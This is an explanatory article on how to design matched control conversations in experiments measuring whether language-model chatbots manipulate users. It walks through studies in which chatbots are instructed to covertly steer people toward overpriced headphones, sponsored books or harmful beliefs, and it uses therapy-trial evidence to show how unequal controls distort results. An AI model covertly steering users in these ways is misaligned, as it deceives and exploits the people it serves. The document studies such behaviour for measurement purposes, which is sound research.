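# Matched control conversations in studies of persuasion and manipulation by language models

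## What a control conversation is for

A control conversation is the conversation that the comparison group has in an experiment on how chatbots influence people. To test whether a language model (the kind of text-producing software behind ChatGPT) can manipulate its users, researchers give one group a manipulative conversation, called the treatment conversation, and then compare that group's beliefs or choices with those of a comparison group. Some comparison groups chat about pets, some read a page of text, and some do nothing. The effect is measured relative to the comparison group, so what the result means depends on what that group did.

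Suppose a shopping assistant helps 200 people choose headphones. For half of them, the assistant has instructions to steer the shopper toward an overpriced pair while seeming impartial. The other half talk to an assistant without those instructions. In the first group, 60 of the 100 people pick the overpriced pair, compared with 30 of the 100 in the second. (The figures are invented, though researchers have run real experiments with manipulative shopping assistants.) But the steering assistant also wrote about 90 words per message, while the neutral assistant wrote about 30.

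If shoppers were assigned to the assistants at random, these results show that something about the steering assistant led more people to the overpriced headphones. But its shoppers also read three times as much text, so the gap of 30 shoppers could have any of several causes, or a mixture of them. The manipulation may have worked as its designers intended. The long messages may have looked more expert, or the shoppers may have got tired and taken the last thing on offer. The extra text may also have included true facts about sound quality, which the neutral assistant would have mentioned too if it had written as much.

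Studies often conflate whether a conversation changed anyone with whether its manipulative content did. A comparison group that has no conversation is enough to test the former, but isolating the effect of the manipulation requires a control conversation that resembles the treatment conversation in every other way. No real pair of conversations is that well matched, so the practical question is which other differences remain and whether they could have produced the gap in outcomes. If message length alone produced it, the apparent effect of manipulation is an artefact.

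### Random assignment and before-and-after ratings

Random assignment means that chance, usually a computer's draw, decides which conversation each participant has. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, a web application randomly assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that talked about a neutral, non-political topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything people bring with them, including prior opinions, patience, trust in chatbots and traits that nobody thought to measure. Small groups can still differ by luck, so researchers use statistical tests to judge how big a gap luck alone would plausibly produce.

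The draw makes the groups of people similar on average, but their conversations happen afterwards and can still differ in unintended ways. In the experiment just described, participants who drew a human partner had to wait longer, because a human persuader had to be free. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two turns (a turn is one message from the participant and the reply to it) and still collect their fee. Participants therefore had some choice over how long they talked, and a more interesting chatbot could have kept them talking for longer.

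Most of these studies measure belief with a rating. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people rate a statement on a slider from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for five to ten turns, and rate the statement again. One of the statements was that overworking can improve life outcomes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics, also subtracts the rating before the conversation from the rating after it and calls the result belief shift. Researchers report such differences in percentage points (pp). One percentage point is one point on a 0–100 scale or on a percentage. In the headphone example, the share of bad purchases is 30 pp higher with the steering assistant, which is also twice as high, and these two correct descriptions sound very different.

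A shift in the treatment group is not yet an effect. People who rate the same statement twice often give two different answers, because they have thought about it some more, or guessed what the researcher hopes to see, or just put the slider down in a slightly different place. Suppose the treatment group moves from 40 to 52 on average and the control group from 40 to 47. The effect is then

(52 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 5 pp.

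Seven of the twelve points also appeared among people whom nobody tried to manipulate. Some researchers leave the first rating out of the formula. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, for example, defines the persuasive effect as the treatment group's mean opinion afterwards minus the control group's. Under random assignment, the calculations with and without the first rating estimate the same quantity, because the groups' starting averages differ only by chance. Including the first rating mostly reduces noise.

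The control group matters even more when a study ignores the direction of change. Shen and colleagues check whether automated manipulation detectors track real belief change, using the absolute size of each person's shift, so a fall of 10 and a rise of 10 both count as 10. The average absolute shift is above zero if even one person moves the slider. Researchers can therefore mistake ordinary fluctuation for influence unless they compare the shifts with those in a group that had no manipulative conversation.

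### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and leaves the listener able to weigh the case and reject it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The paper treats coercion (restricting someone's options by force) and nudging (rearranging how the options appear) as related but separate concepts.

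Shen and colleagues put more weight on concealment. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions and steers people away from rational thinking, and persuasion as arguing openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. They therefore treat the two as separate categories, while Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Much of that disagreement is about words, because what Shen and colleagues call persuasion is close to what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion.

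A more substantial dispute is whether manipulation has to end badly. If an assistant frightened shoppers into buying the best headphones in the shop, Akbulut and colleagues would still count this as manipulation, because they define it by the process and treat harm to a person's reasoning as separate from harm in the outcome. In a post for general readers, Google DeepMind (2026) describes harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, which would exclude this case. The law can be narrower still. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The process definition is more useful for designing an experiment because it specifies what a control conversation has to leave out.

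Good evidence and a manipulative trick can shift a participant's rating by the same amount, so researchers can't tell from the rating alone which one caused the change. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, but they call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to both kinds of influence in the same chat. Researchers use a comparison group to separate the two.

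### Kinds of control

Most designs use one or more of six kinds of comparison. In some experiments, each person has both a steering conversation and a neutral one, about different cases.

| Control | What the comparison group does | Question tested | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Answers the outcome questions without talking to a chatbot | Does having this conversation change people at all? | Nearly everything: time, information, attention to the topic, contact with a chatbot |
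| Static text (static control) | Reads a fixed message, article or set of cards | Does the conversation change people more than reading does? | Replying, answers fitted to the person, usually time and amount of text |
| Off-topic conversation | Talks to the same kind of chatbot about something unrelated to the outcome | Does a persuasive conversation about this issue do more than chatting does? | Thinking about the issue, information about it, guesses about the study's purpose |
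| On-topic neutral conversation | Discusses the same issue with a chatbot that has no instruction to steer | Does steering do more than discussion of the issue? | One-sidedness, plus any difference in length, tone or confidence that comes with the instruction to steer |
| Mirror-image conversation | Talks to a chatbot with the same instructions and the opposite direction | Does opinion follow the direction of the push? | The strength of the arguments on each side and the room that opinions have to move |
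| Same goal without the manipulative tactics | Talks to a chatbot that pursues the same goal without instructions to manipulate | Do the tactics add anything to the pursuit of the goal? | Length and style, and any tactics that the model uses unprompted |

The crudest design compares people who had a conversation with people who had none. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which measures shifts in people's values, participants exchanged at least five messages with one of three chatbots, while a baseline group had no conversation. Because talking takes time, this design cannot separate the effect of the interaction from the effect of the extra minutes.

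Static controls differ mostly in what the text contains. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group flips over information cards on the same topic. The researchers selected cards that favour one choice, just as they instructed the chatbot to argue for one. Because both groups get slanted information, this is a stricter comparison than one with a balanced leaflet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* includes a 200-word persuasive message in place of the conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants either read paragraphs that a partner had written in advance or held a live discussion, and the partner was either a human or a bot. Testing all four combinations lets researchers distinguish the effect of a live exchange from the effect of talking to a machine.

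An off-topic conversation controls for the novelty of chatting to an AI, and roughly for the typing and the time. *Just the Facts* (2026), on dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, uses three, about the American medical system, firefighters, and cats versus dogs. The instructions for the firefighter chat are the same as those for the medical system except for the topic. Those for the cats-and-dogs chat also change the stated purpose to how AI can "debate with human beings", whereas the other versions mention engaging with complicated topics. This difference is small and probably harmless, but it shows how easily an unintended change can accompany the intended one. The larger weakness is that people who talk about firefighters spend no time thinking about their conspiracy theory. Explaining a belief to any patient listener for ten minutes might produce some doubt, and an off-topic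 control cannot detect this.

With an on-topic neutral control, both groups think about the issue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help, after randomly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Two of their groups used the same chat interface, which displayed the sponsored books first. For one group, the books kept their original, neutral descriptions; for the other, the model was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Since the placement is the same, a difference between these groups comes from the instruction to persuade and its effects, which may well include longer messages. A model without instructions to steer can still lean one way, and persuasion is then measured relative to that lean.

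In mirror-image conversations, two chatbots have the same instructions except for the direction in which they push opinion. Their conversations should be similar in length and style, so the effects of those features mostly cancel when the two groups are compared. But without a third group that isn't pushed, the design can't show how much each direction contributed. If opinions end up 8 pp apart, the upward push may have contributed 6 pp and the downward push 2 pp, or one push may have produced the whole difference. The paired conditions of Shen and colleagues come close to this design. Each hidden incentive has a harmful version, which serves the system's owner, and a prosocial version, which serves the user. These are not exact mirror images because they differ in moral character as well as direction.

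A control conversation that keeps the model's goal but removes the manipulative tactics comes closest to testing the effect of manipulative content. Akbulut and colleagues give the model a covert goal in two conditions. In "explicit steering", they also instruct it to use specific manipulative cues. In "non-explicit steering", they leave out that instruction and tell the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The model may still use manipulative cues, so they count the cues in both conditions.

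The goal is covert in both of those conditions, so comparing them measures the effect of the tactics but not of the concealment. A researcher who thinks concealment is what makes influence manipulative needs a different control, one that pursues the same goal openly. Salvi and colleagues include such a condition, in which the chatbot still promotes the sponsored books, but participants see a warning about this beforehand and a label on each promoted book. Two teams that define manipulation differently could therefore both say they had isolated it, even though they had removed different things from their control conversations.

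### Structural features that may differ

A structural feature is any property of a conversation other than its manipulative content. Each of the following features can differ between a treatment and a control conversation and could plausibly change beliefs or choices without any manipulation.

- Message length: longer messages have room for more claims and can look more thorough.
- Number of turns: every extra turn is another chance to answer an objection, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) suggests that longer conversations may foster familiarity and rapport.
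- Time on task: extra minutes allow more thought about the topic, and more fatigue.
- Reply speed: a wait gives people time to reflect, or to drift off to another browser tab.
- Reading level (a score for how hard a text is to read): readers may skip difficult passages, or take difficulty for expertise.
- Topic: discussing an issue can bring to mind considerations that change a rating by themselves.
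- Amount of information: accurate facts change minds too.
- Tone: people may trust a warm or confident partner more, whatever it argues.
- Personalisation: a reply fitted to someone's situation may hold attention better than a generic one.
- Format: typing answers in a chat window is a different activity from flipping cards or reading a page.
- Cognitive load (the mental effort that the conversation demands): a person under strain has less capacity left for checking a claim.
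- Engagement (attention, interest and effort): a bored participant may skim past the arguments.
- Expectations: people who believe that they are talking to a neutral AI may lower their guard.

Some of these features can also be tactics. A seller who puts the price of a subscription after six enthusiastic paragraphs so that readers miss it is using length to manipulate. If the messages in the control conversation are just as long, the comparison will not measure that part of the effect. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as the manipulation before choosing which features to match.

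## What the difference between two conversations measures

A little notation makes the headphone problem exact. Write Y(m, s) for the average shift that a group of people would show after a conversation with manipulative content m and structure s. Let m be 1 if the conversation contains the manipulation and 0 if it doesn't, and let s stand for all the structural features together. If the manipulative conversations have structure s1 and the control conversations have structure s0, the experiment estimates

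Y(1, s1) − Y(0, s0).

The manipulation (m) and the structure (s) both change between the two terms, so the difference mixes their effects even with random assignment.

### An example with four cells

Suppose a researcher could run every combination of content and length. The invented figures below show the average shift, in percentage points, toward whatever the chatbot is promoting.

| | Short messages | Long messages |
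|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 6 |
| Manipulative | 5 | 9 |

A team that compares long manipulative conversations with short neutral ones finds a difference of 9 − 2 = 7 pp. But when the conversations are of equal length, manipulation adds only 3 pp, whether they are short (5 − 2) or long (9 − 6). The other 4 pp come from length (6 − 2), so the unmatched comparison more than doubles the apparent effect of manipulation.

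The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the manipulative chatbot is terse and the neutral one is long-winded, the difference is 5 − 6 = −1 pp. Manipulation then seems to backfire slightly, even though it adds 3 pp at either length.

With these numbers, the two effects simply add up. If the 9 were a 12, manipulation would still add 3 pp to a short conversation, but it would add 6 pp to a long one (12 − 6), perhaps because a trick works better with more text around it. No single number would then describe the effect of manipulation. The unmatched difference would be 10 pp, and how it divides would depend on the order in which the two changes are made. Adding manipulation first attributes 3 pp to manipulation and 7 to length, while adding length first attributes 4 pp to length and 6 to manipulation. The results differ because 3 of the 10 points appear only when manipulation and length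 are combined.

Two teams could both match their conversations perfectly and still measure different effects, one finding 3 percentage points (pp) with short messages and the other 6 pp with long ones. They could report the effect at each length, or average the two according to how common each length is in real use. If 70% of real conversations had long messages, the weighted effect would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 pp.

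### Why a random draw of texts is not enough

The same problem arises whenever researchers use text as a treatment, and political scientists have worked out much of the theory. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer study properties such as negativity, which a researcher can change only by changing the text. They prove that, even with random assignment, the difference between groups measures the effect of that property only if the text's other features are unrelated to it or have no effect on the outcome. Matching is an attempt to meet the first condition.

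In their invented example about attack advertisements and voter turnout, a quarter of the attack ads discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the other ads, and discussing policy is associated with higher turnout. The true effect of an attack is a drop in turnout of 8 percentage points. Simply comparing the two groups gives a drop of 10.7 points, because the attack ads also discuss policy less often.

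Published experiments often run this risk. Fong and Grimmer collected 51 articles with text-based treatments, published between 2015 and 2019 in two leading political science journals. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, some other feature of the text could have caused the effect. One experiment they criticise compared an appeal to vote, phrased in terms of ethnic identity, with an appeal to recycle. Only the appeal to vote mentioned the election, so the result can't show what the ethnic appeal contributed. Of the survey experiments, 97% used a single text for each condition, which amounts to filling in one column of the four-cell table and assuming that the other would look the same.

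A language model makes it easy to write many texts per condition, but those texts can still differ in more than the intended feature. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model learns which words go together in real writing, so an instruction to change one concept can shift others that usually accompany it. *Just the Facts* gives examples of this within conversations. In its "Concise" condition, the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, but its factual claims fell only from 26.2 to 17.7, so its messages were denser as well as shorter, with roughly 3 claims per 100 words instead of 2. In the "No Facts" condition, the AI made only 7.1 claims per conversation, but it also wrote about a third fewer words than in the baseline.

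Imai and Nakamura propose a statistical method for adjusting for confounding features without listing them all in advance. A participant reads a text that an open model, such as Meta's Llama 3, wrote from a randomly chosen prompt. The researchers extract the model's internal representation of that text, a long list of numbers from which the model produced the words. They train a second network to find the parts of the representation, apart from the feature of interest, that predict the participant's answer, and adjust for those parts.

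The repair depends on an assumption called separability, which means that the feature of interest can be changed without changing the other relevant features. In a political biography, one can imagine the same candidate with and without military service. For a manipulative chatbot, whether the assumption holds depends on the tactic. A false deadline takes one sentence, and a harmless sentence of the same length can replace it. A guilt trip in a neutral tone is harder to imagine, and if nobody can write one, it makes no sense to ask what guilt-tripping does with tone held fixed. The method also fits single texts better than conversations, because participants write part of a conversation and their messages affect what the model writes next.

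### Information equivalence

Two texts can match on every feature a computer can count and still leave readers with different pictures of the situation. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) demonstrated this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, using a survey of 3,080 Americans about a country that would soon have a nuclear bomb. To test whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, they told some participants that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

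The simplest version of the survey gave hardly any other details about the country, so the researchers also asked participants to guess ten of its characteristics, including its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The two groups' answers differed on all ten. People who read the word "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was an American ally. If they then opposed an attack, they may have wanted to protect an ally rather than a democracy.

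Information equivalence is the condition that rules this out. It holds when the versions of a text differ in what readers believe about the attribute under study and in nothing else that could affect the outcome. In symbols, if Z is the version that participant i reads and B is that person's beliefs about the background, then

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every participant i.

The condition usually fails because readers make reasonable inferences. Real democracies are richer than average, so a reader who learns that a country is a democracy has reason to guess that it is rich. Researchers can therefore predict the failures by asking what usually goes with the attribute in real life, and then question participants about those things.

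Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking participants to think of the country in the abstract did nothing. Stating details such as trade and alliances reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on wealth, religion or race. Added details can also widen a difference. If the text places the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" changes guesses about its religion more than it does without that detail. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed a democracy. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Readers had little reason to infer anything about the country's past from whether he survived.

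All three versions of the scenario led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. An experiment can therefore violate information equivalence and still get the direction of the effect right, though nobody could have known that it did here without running the other versions.

Chatbot experiments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the steering assistant tells shoppers that only three pairs of the overpriced headphones are left. This tactic works by making shoppers infer that the headphones are popular, so that inference is part of the manipulation. But the pushy line may also make them think they are in a discount shop, where the advice is worthless and the cheapest pair is the safest choice. That could hide part of the tactic's effect, and counting words would not reveal the problem. The researcher could check for it by asking both groups afterwards what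 kind of shop they thought it was. The chance story is harder to use here, because telling shoppers that a coin toss decided which pair the assistant promotes would reveal that it promotes one, and the steering would no longer be covert.

### Nonspecific effects and averaging over placebos

A researcher can ask participants about the side effects she anticipates, but there will be others. Drug trials deal with this by giving the comparison group a placebo, a pill without the active ingredient, so that both groups go through the process of being treated. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, borrow the medical term "nonspecific effects" for the effects of an experiment's ancillary features. In a survey, these might include the effort of reading a paragraph or the mood it leaves the reader in. They reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers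 used placebo texts inconsistently and had little evidence to guide their choice of text.

The choice matters because a placebo text has effects of its own. Suppose a persuasive text shifts opinion by c + n, where c comes from its argument and n from everything else about reading it. If placebo number j shifts opinion by p_j, the comparison gives

c + n − p_j.

A cheerful placebo and a gloomy one produce different estimates of the same argument's effect, so the researcher who picks the placebo has some influence over the result. Porter and Velez recommend averaging over a large collection of placebo texts when nobody knows exactly which nonspecific effects the placebo has to cancel. The quirks of individual texts then mostly average out, and the researcher has less influence over the result.

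To show that this was practical, they used GPT-2, an early language model trained on more than a million news pages, to write 5,000 placebo articles. They used these in two experiments with 2,975 participants in total. The first tested an argument against forgiving student debt. The second tested two versions of a news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally on a university campus, one stressing free speech and the other public safety. Some participants read a placebo article instead, and others read nothing.

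Porter and Velez measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Compared with reading nothing, the free-speech story had an effect of 0.22 and the public-safety story 0.13. Compared with reading the placebo articles, the effects were 0.19 and 0.10, and the public-safety effect was no longer statistically significant. The student-debt argument had an effect of 0.12 in both comparisons.

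This is weak evidence that placebos change conclusions. A fall of 0.03 is small, and the difference between the two baselines was not statistically significant. Only one of the two estimates met the conventional threshold for significance, but we can infer very little from that. The experiments show that the procedure works in practice, and that in these cases it mattered little whether the comparison group read a placebo or nothing.

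Averaging replaces p_j with the mean of all the placebos, so the comparison equals c only if that mean equals n. This cancels the quirks of individual placebos but not the features they share. Participants found the GPT-2 articles less convincing as genuine news than the persuasive texts and more likely to have been written by a computer, and a larger collection of such articles would not have fixed that. Current models would presumably do better, as Porter and Velez expected. Similarly, averaging over five thousand off-topic chats would not remove the effect of their being off-topic. For conversations, averaging therefore makes most sense as a supplement to matching. If a researcher already suspects that a feature such as length matters, it is better to make it equal across conditions, and to vary the control conversations to average out features that nobody has thought of.

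### When matching removes part of the effect

A critic could object to treating length as a nuisance, because length may be how the persuasion works. If it is, a control conversation of equal length removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

Some evidence supports the critic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that when researchers limited an AI to human message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the humans. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), where language models tried to persuade other models, raising the cap on message length generally made the persuader more effective, though not every increase did. Models may respond to length differently from people.

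None of this shows whether the claims themselves change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates the effect of claims by relating the average number the model made under each prompt to participants' average opinion afterwards. Because the prompts were randomly assigned, differences in opinion between them reflect real effects of the prompts. But a prompt that produces more claims may also produce a more confident tone or better arguments, so the number of claims is only one possible cause of those differences, for the reason that Imai and Nakamura give.

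Suppose the critic is right anyway, and information accounts for most of the persuasion. In the first version of the four-cell table, the instruction to manipulate made the chatbot write more, and the extra text moved people by 4 pp. The instruction caused that shift, but a matched comparison leaves it out. Fong and Grimmer similarly advise researchers not to adjust for the negative tone of attack advertisements, because the tone is part of what makes them attacks.

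Whether length resembles tone in this respect depends on how the researcher defines manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use a process definition, under which accurate and relevant facts don't count as manipulation, and an honest salesperson could offer as many of them as a dishonest one. If a study attributes the effect of these facts to manipulation, a talkative honest chatbot will look more manipulative than a terse dishonest one. A study that uses the process definition should therefore include the amount of information in s and match it in the control conversation.

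But length can also be a tactic, for instance when a chatbot makes claims faster than anyone can check them. Researchers can ask whether a chatbot with the same goal, but without the tactics under study, would have reason to write as much. If so, length is structure, but if the extra text serves only to overwhelm or distract, it is part of m. One-sided selections of true facts fall between the two, and reasonable researchers could classify them differently.

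A team that can't decide whether to match conversations on length can run all four combinations of short or long conversations, with or without the tactics. This takes more participants, but it gives the effect of the tactics at each length and the effect of length with and without the tactics, so readers can apply their own definition of manipulation. Adjusting statistically for a feature afterwards is a poor substitute when participants influenced that feature, as they often do with the number of turns, because the adjustment can introduce a new bias.

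### The total effect and the content effect

The dispute about over-matching largely dissolves once the two questions have separate names. Let s(1) be the structure that an agent's conversations take on when it has instructions to manipulate, and s(0) the structure they take on when it doesn't. The total effect of deploying the manipulative agent is

Y(1, s(1)) − Y(0, s(0)).

The effect of its manipulative content, at a given structure s, is

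Y(1, s) − Y(0, s).

In the first four-cell table, the total effect is 7 pp and the content effect is 3 pp. Both numbers are correct, but reporting the 7 pp as the effect of the tactics would be a mistake.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) drew a similar distinction in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, an early draft of their work on information equivalence. If researchers want to measure the effect of describing a country as a democracy, everything readers infer from the word is part of that effect. These inferences are a problem only if the researchers want to learn about democracy itself.

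The two questions call for different control conversations.

| Feature | Total effect of deploying the agent | Effect of the manipulative content |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, payment and outcome questions | Equal | Equal |
| Underlying model, chat window and technical delays | Equal | Equal |
| Topic or task | Equal at the start; the agent may change the subject | Equal throughout |
| Message length and reading level | Free to differ | Equal |
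| Number of turns and time spent | Free to differ | Equal |
| Accurate information | Free to differ | Equal |
| Tone and personalisation | Free to differ | Equal, unless they are among the tactics under study |
| Manipulative tactics | Different | Different |

"Free to differ" applies only to differences that the agents produce themselves. If the steering assistant writes 90 words per message because it is trying to sell something, the extra words are part of the total effect, but they are not if the difference exists only because the researcher accidentally capped the neutral assistant at 30. An unmatched comparison with accidental differences measures neither the total effect nor the content effect.

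The total effect also depends on what the manipulative agent would replace. A shop that already has a neutral assistant should use it as the control, while a shop without any assistant should use an ordinary product page and may measure quite a different effect.

The distinction matters for predicting what a ban would achieve. Suppose the shop's assistant shifts people by 9 pp, as in the first table, and a regulator forbids the manipulative tactics but not the long messages. The shift would fall to 6 pp, but a regulator who relied on the unmatched difference of 7 pp would have expected it to fall to 2 pp.

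## Evidence from therapy trials and surveys that unequal controls change results

The figures in the headphone example are invented, but researchers in other fields have measured how much an unequal control changes a result. The closest of these fields is psychotherapy, where the treatment is also a conversation. The comparison group in a trial may get a different conversation, a pill, ordinary medical care or a place on a waiting list.

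### Structurally equivalent placebos in psychotherapy

A psychotherapy placebo is typically a series of meetings with a sympathetic listener who leaves out the components that, in theory, make the therapy work. In *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy*, Baskin, Tierney and colleagues (2003) compared such placebos with the therapies on the number and length of sessions, the format (individual or group), the therapists' training, and whether clients were free to discuss the problem they came with. They considered a placebo structurally equivalent if it matched the therapy on these features, so one that kept clients on neutral topics did not qualify, regardless of session length.

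Therapy had an advantage of about 0.47 standard deviations over non-equivalent placebos and about 0.15 over equivalent ones, and the team considered the smaller advantage negligible. The apparent benefit was roughly two thirds smaller in the trials with an equivalent control.

*The design and evaluation of a health education control* illustrates what it takes to make a control equivalent to a treatment. The trial gave patients with brain injuries either cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, or health education as the control. Both groups had eight 60-minute sessions over eight weeks. The same six neuropsychologists delivered both programmes, with training and regular supervision for each.

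In many trials, the control group gets far fewer sessions than the therapy group. In the studies of depression in young people that *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* reviews, therapy groups had 12.9 sessions on average and control groups had 5.7. The difference remained significant after the reviewers excluded waiting lists. Many trials also described their control conditions too poorly for the reviewers to quantify them.

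A control therapy can have the same number of sessions as the treatment and still be less carefully prepared. *Control condition design and implementation features in controlled trials* (Mohr, Ho and colleagues, 2014) analysed 125 trials of therapy for depression. The therapy's advantage was smaller when the control therapists also had a manual, training and supervision. The therapists' experience made no significant difference. The same problem can arise in chatbot studies, where a team may spend weeks refining the manipulative prompt but only a few minutes writing the neutral one. The neutral chatbot may then be worse at conversation generally, even if it runs on the same model and writes messages of the same length.

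### What a small difference means

The result from Baskin and colleagues could mean that therapy works mainly through what most therapies share, such as attention, sympathy and a chance to talk. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an earlier meta-analysis that is consistent with this reading. That meta-analysis attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and nearly half to nonspecific factors, which leaves roughly a sixth for whatever is specific to a particular therapy.

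But a good enough placebo may itself be a therapy. Researchers have repeatedly used brief supportive psychotherapy as a control, and according to *Supportive Evidence* it has generally improved depression and anxiety as much as other therapies have. A difference near zero between two treatments doesn't show whether both work or neither does. Enck and Zipfel (2019) write in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* that how often and how intensively a patient meets the therapist is a nonspecific factor in drug trials but has specific effects in psychotherapy. The over-matching objection therefore applies to contact time as well as to message length.

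Some evidence suggests that a therapy's particular ingredients matter. In *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, interpersonal therapy, which concentrates on a patient's relationships, outperformed supportive therapy by 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.54). This evidence is weak because only this pair, out of 21 pairs of therapies, showed a clear difference, and chance alone could easily produce one. Whether all therapies work equally well remains controversial, as Sanders (2026) notes in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*.

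A component study could help to settle the matter. It compares a full therapy with the same therapy minus one ingredient, much as a chatbot study might keep the model's goal and remove its tactics. The trouble is sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

participants. A difference of 0.48, a typical advantage of therapy over placebo, takes about 70 people per group. Removing one ingredient should make less difference than removing them all, and if the difference is half as large, each group needs four times as many people. *Are the parts as good as the whole?* puts the requirement at over 250 per group, while the average sample in the studies it collected was 23. Most of those studies would have missed a real effect of that size.

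The same arithmetic applies to chatbot studies. In the first four-cell table, the unmatched difference was 7 percentage points and the matched difference was 3. If answers vary equally in both comparisons, detecting the smaller difference takes more than five times as many participants. A team that improves its control without enlarging its sample may find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the tactics don't work.

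### Waiting lists and usual care

Controls weaker than a placebo produce even larger effects. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) compared trials using waiting-list controls with trials using usual care, meaning whatever treatment patients would ordinarily get. They collected 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

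| | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of therapy over control | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Improvement in the therapy group | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Improvement in the control group | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Patients in therapy improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial. Most of the gap arises because people on waiting lists improved less than other controls. After a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the difference in therapy's advantage remained significant, but the difference between the control groups did not. (The rows don't subtract exactly because the first uses a different standard deviation from the other two.)

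A waiting list may even make people less likely to improve. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (2020) combines 123 trials and estimates that the odds of responding were almost twice as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. Perhaps people who expect therapy soon put off other attempts to get better. A control conversation could similarly exaggerate the effect of a manipulative chatbot if the neutral chatbot irritates participants so much that they hold their views more firmly.

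All these comparisons between kinds of control are observational, because nobody randomly assigned the trials to their controls. Cuijpers and colleagues found that waiting-list trials recruited more often from the community and used more guided self-help. The gap remained after they adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but there may be others. *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (Replication Index, 2026), a blog reanalysis of another collection of trials, found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations after dropping imprecise, non-Western and negative results. The result from Baskin and colleagues has the same weakness. A team that builds an equal placebo is probably more careful elsewhere too, and more careful trials tend to find smaller effects.

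Chatbot researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a matched or an unmatched control within one experiment. Only three of the 333 depression trials included both a waiting list and usual care, but adding another control chatbot takes little more than another prompt and more participants. The sizes of the therapy effects don't carry over to chatbot studies, because therapy lasts for weeks, during which many patients would recover anyway, and patients come because they want to change. People who chat about headphones for ten minutes don't have time to change on their own and haven't come wanting to.

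### Expectations in cognitive training

Two conversations can match on every structural feature and still lead participants to expect different things. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) raises this problem mainly for studies of whether video games improve attention and other mental abilities. These studies often had an active control, in which the comparison group played a different game for the same number of hours. But unlike someone who swallows a placebo pill, players know which game they are playing. If they expect a fast action game to improve their attention and Tetris not to, those given the action game may try harder on the attention test.

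Boot and colleagues showed people a video of one of the games, described the tests and asked whether playing would improve their scores. People expected the action game to help on the kinds of visual and attention tests where training studies had reported gains. The active control therefore had not ruled out expectations as a cause of those gains, though the survey doesn't prove that expectations caused them.

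Researchers can measure expectations in a separate sample, as Boot and colleagues did, or in the experiment itself. Using a separate sample avoids influencing the experiment's participants, but their expectations may differ from the sample's once they have played for a few hours. Asking participants beforehand may create the expectation, while answers given afterwards may reflect how well they think they did. With either method, researchers have to ask about each outcome separately, because someone may expect a game to help with reaction time but not with memory.

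Later experiments manipulated expectations directly. In *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), Foroughi and colleagues recruited students with two flyers, one promising cognitive enhancement and the other only course credit. Everyone did the same hour of training. Those who had answered the cognitive enhancement flyer gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not improve. But the students chose which flyer to answer, so the groups may have differed in more than their expectations.

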